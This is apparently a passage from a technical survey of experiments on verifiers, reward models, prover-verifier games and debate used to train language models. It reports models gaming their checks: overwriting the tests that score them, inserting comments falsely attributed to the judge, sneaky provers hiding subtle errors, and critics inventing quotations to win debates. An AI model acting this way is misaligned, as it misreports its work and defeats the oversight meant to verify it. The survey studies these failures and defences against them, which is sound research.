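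Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule checkers with model judges in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers the rule checkers accepted were correct, but that the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, which presents the same study under another title, adds that these false rejections become a bigger problem as the policy gets stronger.

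The model judges were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but that didn't make them safer to train against. The policy learned to fool a fine-tuned generative judge, which writes its verdict as text, but not a discriminative judge, which outputs only a score. The generative judge's marks diverged from true accuracy at around step 450. Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns could fool generative judges in up to 78% of cases. A hybrid that applied rules first and then a model raised accuracy by 2.3 points and increased training time by about a quarter.

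Whether a policy finds a flaw can depend on chance. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, ten training runs against the same kind of judge differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly by submitting empty answers. Other flaws do little harm. One set of incomplete software tests accepted wrong programs, which raised the training score by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and those programs didn't become more common over 800 steps.

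A checker can also apply its test perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff and colleagues gave models logic puzzles that required a general rule for sorting examples into classes. The checker tested only whether the examples ended up in the right classes, a flaw similar to that of the sorting specification that accepted a list of five 5s. Some trained models listed the class of each example instead of finding a rule, and Gupta and Joshi report that one did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. From about step 250, true performance stalled while the checker's score kept rising. A stricter checker, which required the answer to work on a puzzle with the same structure but different names, kept the two scores from diverging.

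### Tests that the learner can alter

Some policies can change the check itself because they work on the computer that holds the tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues studied this with a model that could either solve a number puzzle or overwrite the test. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and that their true performance stalled.

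The results were worse when models had first learned from another model's worked examples, of which 1.2% contained cheating. Two of six such models, both Qwen, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. Removing the examples that passed the verifier without solving the puzzle eliminated the inherited cheating.

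Cheating can also fade and then return. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang trained models on coding problems and let them overwrite the program that scored their answers. The first attempts failed and earned no reward, so the models stopped making them. Later attempts succeeded. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of its answers and solved 1.2% of the problems.

According to Gupta and Joshi, this happened most readily when honest reward was scarce. GRPO's scoring may explain why. If one answer in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, but if four pass, each gets 1. GRPO therefore very strongly reinforces a single successful cheat on a problem that the model can't solve honestly. A fall in cheating early in training is weak evidence that the cheating has gone away.

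Wu and Tang also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked the cheating. When they lowered the advantage of answers that showed this pattern, the cheating rate fell to 24.9% and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%. When they suppressed the pattern only while the trained model was answering, the model still cheated 72.3% of the time.

### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi find the same division across the 58 studies in their survey. False acceptances that the policy can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Errors tied to particular questions, which the policy can't trigger at will, lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm. For example, when the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and by 9.8 points with all of it wrong.

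A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set only roughly predicts the result of training. In one comparison, judges with accuracy of 81% or lower made the policy worse than before training, while judges with accuracy of 92% or higher improved it. But a mathematics checker that was far more accurate than its rival as a classifier added only 0.8 points when used as the reward.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few went beyond 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematical tasks. Several central results come from one random seed or one pairing of policy and judge. This is a serious weakness because half the runs against a judge may collapse while the others do not. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare the direction of effects across studies, not their size. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable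 false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models. For agents that carry out long tasks, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers but no training experiments.

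## Experiments in which the verifier is retrained

When a learner finds a way to fool a verifier, developers can add the outputs that fooled it to the verifier's training data and retrain it. In theory this can produce a sound verifier, but the learner and verifier can also cycle without converging, or settle while the verifier still makes some errors. The verifier's training accuracy can be high in all three cases, so experimenters need to test it separately.

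### Attacking a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues point out that a verifier can score well without checking anything. If false claims tend to come with a recognisable kind of message, the verifier can learn to spot those messages and ignore the proof. They therefore froze the trained verifier and attacked it, both by continuing to train the prover against it and by using a powerful optimiser to adjust individual messages to maximise the verifier's confidence.

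"Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" compared adversarial training with cooperative training, in which the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers correctly. A cooperative prover can signal the answer, and the verifier can believe it without checking. Verifiers from both kinds of training accepted every true claim. Under attack, the adversarially trained verifiers rejected all false claims in the Binary Erasure Channel game and at least 99% in the blue-plus task, while the cooperatively trained ones rejected none. The paper's tables report these results as precision of 1.0 and 0.0, but the captions call the same figures specificity, which is the share of false claims rejected. They can't be precision, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.

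The networks in these experiments were very small. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that their verifiers might accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues ran a larger version of the game in 2024 with models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller verifier scores them. Each round has two phases:

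1. A new verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. A new prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. Its prompt assigns it either the helpful or the sneaky role.

The prover and verifier both restart from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. They train on separate sets of problems.

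The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch:

$$R=\begin{cases} s\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here s is +1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. A sneaky prover gets −0.1 for a correct solution that scores 0.1 above average, but −1 for an incorrect solution that scores below average. The prover therefore has to prioritize being convincing over fitting its role.

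In each of the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote incorrect solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more training steps each time. Its mistakes also became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious errors, while later ones might contain a single mistake in turning words into an equation.

As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged its solutions faster and more accurately. A prover trained only to be correct eventually produced largely unintelligible solutions, but it was more accurate than the helpful prover. Kim and Lee put the accuracies at about 80% and 60% respectively, and their own method tries to remove this "legibility tax".

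### The size of the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the game with verifiers of different sizes. They also tried a simpler version, which they call iterative Goodharting, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this version, the prover isn't assigned a role, and its reward is the verifier's score. Each round ends when the prover's accuracy falls below 20%, and solutions from throughout the round go into the next verifier's training data.

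| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Helpful and sneaky roles | Iterative Goodharting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility | Small benefit |
| 1/1,000 | More robust over the rounds, but some attacks worked until round 4 | Small benefit, with some setbacks between rounds |
| 1/100 | No attack worked after the initial round | Among the largest benefits |
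| Equal | No gain in robustness, and strong provers with poor legibility | Small benefit |

The attacks in the second column came from new provers trained for up to 8,000 steps, either only to play the sneaky role or only to maximise the verifier's score. A very small verifier may fail because it can't follow the solutions at all, while one the same size as the prover may fail because a prover so similar to it can predict its mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues also say that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

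Iterative Goodharting generally made the verifier last longer before the prover's accuracy collapsed, but this improvement only sometimes carried over to attacks that used the other rewards. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people became no better at judging the prover's solutions.

### What five rounds can show

The increase in training steps shows that the verifier became harder to fool with these particular attacks, but not that it was sound or that more rounds would have made it so. The steps are also a slightly biased measure for the verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute, because Kirchner and colleagues chose its mixture of old and new solutions partly by checking whether robustness increased over the rounds. The result at 1/100 is stronger evidence because they used the same mixture there without retuning it.

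The first few rounds can be misleading, as they were with another of their rewards. Under this reward, a solution that fits the prover's role earns the verifier's score, and any other solution earns a fixed penalty. This matches the conditions of the equilibrium theorem better than the reward in the main experiment, but training with it went worse. The sneaky prover succeeded faster each round from round 1 to round 3, and the trend reversed only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles. If so, the style of the written solutions was another "tell" that let the verifier separate the provers without learning to find mistakes.

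The design reduces the risk of cycling. As in fictitious play, the verifier trains against a mixture of past provers, so their tricks stay in its data. However, the prover trains only against the newest verifier, and neither side's training is guaranteed to find a best response.

### Checking code

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several kinds of prover-verifier game on programs. They took correct solutions to coding problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert subtle bugs into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, which had to decide whether each program was correct. Over eight rounds, they retrained both models from scratch on all earlier conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict.

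In every game, the verifier did better than one trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, around 11%, came from games in which the verifier could question one prover, or two provers that couldn't communicate with each other.

However, the verifier trained alone and the one in the debate game drifted towards rejecting nearly everything, because only their correct verdicts became training data. Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of correct programs and 20% of buggy ones. Given 50 programs of each kind, it correctly accepts 20 and correctly rejects 40. Two thirds of its new training examples are then rejections, although half the programs were correct. The 30 correct programs that it wrongly rejected never enter the data, so the training does not correct its bias towards rejection.

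To fix this, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answers and reduced the share of replacements over time. This largely stopped the drift. The verifier trained alone became much more accurate, while average accuracy in the games changed little, rising in some and falling in others. So part of the original 11% gain probably came from comparing the games with a badly trained verifier.

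They also ran each trained system ten times on every test program and counted the programs that the verifier always got wrong. Repeating the conversation can't correct these errors. The replacement method reduced them in every game, especially in debate.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tested their split between a solver and a translator on grade-school maths. The solver was Llama-2-7B, trained only to get the right answer, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The solver's accuracy was 57.0%, and 56.9% after the faithful translator rewrote its solutions. Their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%.

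This comparison is weak evidence about whether the solutions became easier to check. The translator gets the solver's answer in its prompt, so it can keep the solver's accuracy just by copying that answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time on test problems. The ordinary game may also have done poorly because, as Kim and Lee note, its prover had no separate space for reasoning before it wrote the proof. They didn't test the solutions on people.

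In one example from round 8, the problem is to find the total number of books lent by a library that lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The faithful translator works out 42 and 126 and answers 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator works out the same two numbers but answers 126. Training has made the faithful solution shorter, but it now omits the only step that the sneaky solution gets wrong.

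Kim and Lee trained their game for eight rounds and published the training curves for the first two. The sneaky translator needed more steps to catch up in the second round than in the first, as in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee stopped the ordinary game in round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score within eight passes through the data. The verifier may have become robust by then, but the sneaky prover may also have been too weak, because training could adjust only a tiny number of its parameters.

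### Hardening a judge

Developers can also retrain a judge on known exploits without training an adversary alongside it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), in which short strings of text could flip a judge's verdict from "no" to "yes". The researchers searched for such strings, retrained the judge to resist them, and used the retrained judge to train a policy.

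The ordinary judge led to eight collapses on two datasets, and the hardened judge prevented all of them. Over ten runs, the average number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had accounted for much of the ordinary judge's average.

A new search against the hardened judges still found strings that got 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers accepted, but the policy didn't find these remaining flaws during training. A stronger policy or a longer run might find them. The experiment used only one pairing of policy and judge, so it can't show how much stronger the policy would have to be.

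### Adversarial training of reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for exploits in reward models by training a second policy to find them. This attacker earns a high reward if the target model rates an answer highly and another reward model rates it badly:

$$R_{\text{attack}} = R_1-\lambda R_2$$

Here R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the other model's score, and λ is a weight, usually above 1. The formula applies only if R₁ is above a threshold; otherwise the attacker gets a large penalty. The threshold keeps the attacker from producing answers that both models score low.

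The method found weaknesses in three leading reward models of the time. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave higher scores to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack had worked in 79% to 100% of the cases they saw, depending on the model.

In separate experiments on smaller reward models, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data as bad examples and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and further rounds helped little. A policy trained against the hardened model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary model. In tests with a simulated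 true reward, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that exploitation began later. The process took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

In this loop, the reward model is effectively the candidate, and the attacker checks it. Like CEGIS, the loop stops when the attacker finds no counterexample, but the attacker hasn't searched every possible answer. The attacker looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses bad answers that both rate highly.

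Adversarial training can make a reward model better for training policies even if the reward model does worse on ordinary examples. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared policies trained against reward models with different amounts of adversarial training. The reward model with the most adversarial training had a higher error on held-out data than the original, but judges preferred the policies trained against it, and those policies stayed closer to their starting behaviour.

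Which errors a patch fixes can matter more than how many it fixes. *Wrong the Same Way* compares two patches to a verifier that removed the same number of errors. Over ten training runs, the true accuracy of the resulting policies differed by up to 38 percentage points. A developer who counts only the false acceptances a patch removes could therefore choose the much worse patch.

### Exploits that survive patching

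An adversary can often get around a patch to the verifier quickly. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) studies rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge uses to grade open-ended answers. An adversary writes an answer that scores higher than an honest one, the system adds criteria to close the loophole, and the adversary attacks again.

In the first round, the system patched 293 exploits. The adversary then found a new exploit in 247 of those cases (84%), and the system patched these too. Before the repairs, the honest answer had the highest score on only 0.1% of the affected tasks. Afterwards it had the highest score on 33%, so an exploit could still match or beat it on about two thirds. The repairs still raised overall accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%. The system processed no exploits beyond these 540, so the results don't show how many more the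 adversary would have found in a third round.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, patched exploits throughout training. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, including 32 based on real regulations whose loopholes were later closed. A language model proposed strategies for doing well under the rules, and a second model simulated the results. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, and strategies that broke an added rule earned nothing.

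The system never removes a patch, so each rejection should permanently rule out at least one strategy, as in CEGIS. But the strategies are free-form text, so there are too many to exhaust this way. Liu and colleagues report that the process doesn't settle. New patches push the model towards subtler loopholes, and patches written by language models often block one version of a strategy without removing the weakness behind it.

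The experiment provides limited evidence about retrained verifiers for two reasons. The model gets a higher reward for a strategy that beats the best score so far, which encourages it to keep looking for new loopholes. Also, the simulator that scores the strategies stays fixed and only the written rules change, so the experiment is closer to repairing an incomplete specification than to retraining a verifier.

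### One model as solver and verifier

Some developers train a single model to write answers and to judge them. They don't need a second model, and the verifier is always given the solver's newest answers. But the same parameters determine both the answers and the verdicts, so the model can get a higher reward by judging less strictly.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes "always-yes collapse", in which a model trained on its own verdicts becomes too lenient. In one run, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the reward it gave itself rose. The paper proposes stabilisers to prevent this. With a fixed external verifier, a policy can still exploit the verifier's errors but can't make it more lenient.

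Access to true answers removes the incentive to be lenient, but other problems remain. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a model to write programs and to score them. The programs earn a reward only if they pass a set of trusted tests, and the scores earn a reward if they agree with the results of those tests. The paper describes two ways in which this training can still collapse:

- **Safe scores.** The verifier gives every program a score of about 0.5, which is never very wrong. To prevent this, the paper rewards only scores close to 0 or 1.
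- **Empty programs.** If the verifier trains on pairs of wrong programs, the model can start writing empty ones. They fail the tests, but they are so easy to recognise as wrong that the verifier earns a high reward.

With these issues under control, joint training produced better programs than training the solver alone with reinforcement learning, even when the model had only one attempt at each problem. Unlike the *Soft-SVeRL* run, joint training still used the trusted tests to determine which programs were correct.

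### Rewards from a majority vote

When developers have no trusted answers, they can have the model answer the same question many times and reward every answer that matches the most common one. The verifier is then the model's own most common answer, so it changes whenever the model does.

This can work surprisingly well at first. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of training in *TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025), the most common answer was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. Both can be true because a weak model's wrong answers vary. Suppose a model answers a question 64 times, always wrongly, and its most common answer appears five times. Those five answers are wrongly rewarded, but the other 59 correctly get no reward, so 92% of the rewards are right. In the same experiment, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 12.9% to 40.2%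 on a set of competition problems.

Training makes the most common answer even more common. If all 64 answers eventually agree on the same wrong number, every one of them is wrongly rewarded. The model learns nothing from equal rewards, so it keeps giving the wrong answer with high confidence.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) studied several rewards that a model can compute from its own answers. On large training sets, all of them eventually led to collapse, by about step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the accuracy of the model's answers during training fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, again with a rising reward.

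Average accuracy can hide the early damage. Across three models in one experiment, training made the models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learn to solve only 0.7% new ones, even though average accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. The models had probably become more consistent on problems they could already solve fairly often.

A small amount of outside checking can prevent much of this. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority answer earned a reward only if the proof checker Lean could confirm it. Across nine benchmarks, this worked about as well as training with the true answers. One model averaged 35.40 with Lean's checks and 35.56 with the true answers. In another study, true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

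Even a poor outside verifier can help if the vote doesn't depend entirely on it. In one experiment, only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier approved were correct. Giving its approved answers extra weight in the vote improved results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer it rejected made results worse. Other methods slow the collapse without outside information, but they can't correct a wrong answer that the model consistently prefers.

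## Experiments with debate between language models

Researchers have tested debate in two ways. Some give a judge a debate to read and measure whether the verdicts improve. Others train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, so that the debaters learn whatever wins. Debate that helps a judge before training can still be a poor basis for training, because training may produce debaters that the same judge can't evaluate reliably. The theorems on debate describe debaters who have already reached an equilibrium, so only long training runs can show whether real models reach one.

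### Three trials from 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and a program checked the quotations against the text. The researchers did not train the debaters. In the main test, they sampled 16 versions of each argument and had another model pick the most persuasive.

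Judges did much better with a debate than with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the adviser was. When human judges chose the wrong side of a debate, it was usually because the debater on the right side had quoted poor evidence.

These judges depended on the debaters because they couldn't read the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks, including six in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on all nine, but on those six, debate mostly lost its advantage over no help. On the text-only tasks among the six, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than without help, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant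 difference. The weakest judge did worse with a debate, as did the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters.

The researchers also examined 12 wrong verdicts on logic puzzles. Eleven came from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winning argument.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further and trained the debaters. A small Llama model debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories, and training made it more likely to produce the speeches that the judge found more convincing. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that had been fine-tuned on human verdicts and was not trained further. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a single adviser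 in the same way brought no such gain in the judge's accuracy.

| Trial | Debaters trained? | Judge trained? | Accuracy with debate | With a single adviser | With no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | No | No | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | No | Practice only | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), hidden article | No | No | Best, except with the weakest judge | Worse than debate | Usually worse than debate |
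| Kenton and colleagues (2024), nothing hidden | No | No | Mixed | Worse than debate | About as good as debate |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes, in two rounds | Once, then fixed | 77% | 68% | – |

Rebuttals explain little of the gain in the last row. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches from two advisers who had never seen each other's arguments, accuracy was 75%, almost as high as with a debate. One-round debates, which leave no room for a reply, worked as well as two-round ones. Training did change how the models used evidence. The debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the adviser quoted 70% fewer.

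### Newer judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on scientific developments that few of them knew about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and neither the debaters nor the judges received training. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so people did only moderately well even with a debate.

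Model judges started much higher and gained less. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Weighted voting brought groups of people to 65%. Adding more model judges didn't help significantly, as one would expect if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions that may explain some of these mixed results. Debate raised the judge's score on programming problems and visual puzzles by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of critic and judge, but brought no benefit in the other two. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. A critic that meets the first condition before training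 may stop meeting it if it learns to win in other ways.

### A long training run against a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. The debate has two players: Alice solves a hard maths problem, and Bob criticises her solution. A weaker, frozen judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. The same Gemini model plays both roles and learns from both. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

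Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. She inserted comments falsely attributed to the judge or to Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without Bob, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. More importantly, accuracy with Bob stayed near its peak instead of falling. Developers who lack true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

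Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. If x is the share of Alice's answers that are right and q the share that the judge accepts, then

$$\text{MCC} = J\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{q(1-q)}}$$

so MCC always has the same sign as J. It fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

The researchers tested whether the strategies had settled by pitting each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. If the players were cycling, newer versions would keep beating slightly older opponents. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%, with no clear sign of cycling. The versions were only 5% of the run apart, so the test could have missed a very slow cycle.

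Some of the delay in exploitation may come from slower learning rather than from debate, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A baseline slowed by the same amount would show how much. The researchers also acknowledge that they overstate the certainty of the two-point gain by treating several answers to the same problem as independent.

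They don't know why accuracy levelled off below the result with an answer key. In a separate test, they used the true answers to train Bob on two tasks. He learned to classify Alice's solutions fairly well, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This suggests that the judge, as well as Bob's ability to find errors, limits what debate can achieve.

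### Critics that fool the judge

An added critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

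Instructions to be honest didn't help. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward for attacking them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. With a weaker judge, which had its reasoning turned off and its reply limited to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. Training with the weaker judge and the extra turn made Alice nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge without it.

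The solver (Alice) can improve even while the critic (Bob) is fooling the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe another team's experiment in which Alice became more accurate although Bob was winning with spurious objections. This fits the theory of fixed verifiers, since such objections can lower J without making it negative.

### Training the critic and the judge

It remains unclear whether the critic has to learn. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) without updating any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. The group then simulated a stronger solver by favouring the solutions that the judge scored highest, and a stronger critic by favouring the criticisms that most lowered the judge's scores.

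On a set of programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Choosing the strongest criticisms made no measurable further difference on these problems or on two other types of task. The tests covered only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small effect.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from preliminary training runs, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Training puts more pressure on the critic than sampling does. Sampling can only select from answers that the model already gives, and a trick that appears in one answer in 10,000 has about a 0.5% chance of being among 50 samples. Training can make such a trick common once it has succeeded, and a frozen critic can't learn to expose it.

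The judge stayed fixed in all of these training runs. In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic described a design that also trains the judge, using questions with known answers and a fixed group of debaters. Arnesen and colleagues report that this earlier work produced no significant gain in judge accuracy. Hammond and Adam-Day retrained the verifier in their debate game, but for only eight rounds. None of this work shows whether debaters and a judge that keep learning from each other would converge.

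### A trial of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe their study as the first end-to-end trial of prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to stop Alice from hiding a flaw that Bob can't find. They also used QuALITY. The prover starts with the claim that a particular answer is correct and splits it into subclaims. The estimator, which can read the story, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, and the prover picks one to split further. Eventually, a stronger language model checks the last claim several times and takes a majority vote.

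The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. After every batch of debates, the estimator trained to reduce its Brier score, (y − p)², where p is its probability and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. After every fifth batch, the prover trained with GRPO and a KL penalty. Its reward favoured subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and arguments that led to a correct final answer.

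Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely relevant to the claims they were meant to support, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%. An estimator that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the truth is.

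The results don't support the abstract's claim that the players "converge to degenerate strategies" and exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They describe two trained baselines, one that answers directly and one that uses ordinary debate, but report no results for either. They also don't report accuracy on new questions.

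They explain this as a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, in which a strategy can be best at equilibrium even though gradient training has no usable signal that leads to it. The theorem does not rule out this mismatch, but the trial also departs from the theorem in several ways.

| In the theorem | In the trial |
|---|---|
| Alice chooses the answer she defends | The answer may come from another model or from the list of options |
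| Alice bets on whether an estimate is too high or too low | The prover only picks a subclaim |
| Bob also estimates how the subclaims depend on one another | The estimator gives one probability per subclaim |
| Small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the main claim | The final check runs several times, and many subclaims are unrelated to the main claim |
| Neither player could gain much by changing strategy | The players barely learn the game |

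Ignoring the dependence between subclaims matters even in the earlier example, where exactly one of the ten subclaims is false. If Bob treated the subclaims as independent, his 90% estimates would give the main claim a 35% chance of being true, when the correct chance is zero. The repeated checks do not make an argument stable either, because they only reduce random errors in the final verdict.

The training signal was also weak. The verdict on the last claim supplied labels for the claims above it, although a true subclaim doesn't make the main claim true. The prover was updated once every five rounds, so it received only 20 updates in 100 rounds. Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not merely a matter of scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates and poor subclaims among their limitations, and no experiment separates these causes.

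The trial therefore shows that small models failed to learn one version of the game, but not whether capable models would converge in the game the theorem describes. It also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, the problem the protocol was meant to solve. For future trials, Guan and Hou recommend first making the final verdicts reliable and the subclaims coherent. They then recommend training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, freezing it while the prover learns, and only then training the two together.

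## Experiments with adversarial training: when the search for attacks is too weak

In adversarial training, the learner is a classifier and the verifier is a search for attacks. The classifier trains on the altered pictures that the search finds. Adversarial training has a longer experimental record than debate, and researchers can also attack a trained classifier years later with a stronger search to find out what the original search missed.

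The permitted changes are tiny. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255.

### Training against a many-step search

Nobody can find the most damaging change exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random permitted change, then repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and pulls back any value past the limit. To check whether this search was missing much worse attacks, they ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of pictures. The runs found different changes with nearly the same loss. An isolated, much worse attack could still exist, but searches of this kind seemed unlikely to find one.

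Training looked stable too. The loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily, with no sign of cycling, perhaps because the search starts over against each version of the classifier and so never lags behind it. But stable training didn't guarantee a useful classifier, since a network that was too small settled into giving the same answer for every picture.

The larger CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of ordinary pictures right. Its accuracy on attacked pictures fell as the search for attacks took more steps, from 56.1% with one step to 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with twenty. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true value, because a better search can find attacks that a weaker one missed.

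### How a classifier can hide attacks

As a simple example, suppose a picture has a single pixel, which an attacker may change by up to 8 in either direction. The classifier's loss rises as the change goes from 0 to +4, where the classifier makes an error, then falls between +4 and +8. A single-step search follows the slope at 0 and jumps straight to +8, where the classifier is correct, so it misses the error. A search that takes steps of 2 reaches +4 and finds it. Training against the single-step search can leave the error at +4 in place, because that point is never used in training.

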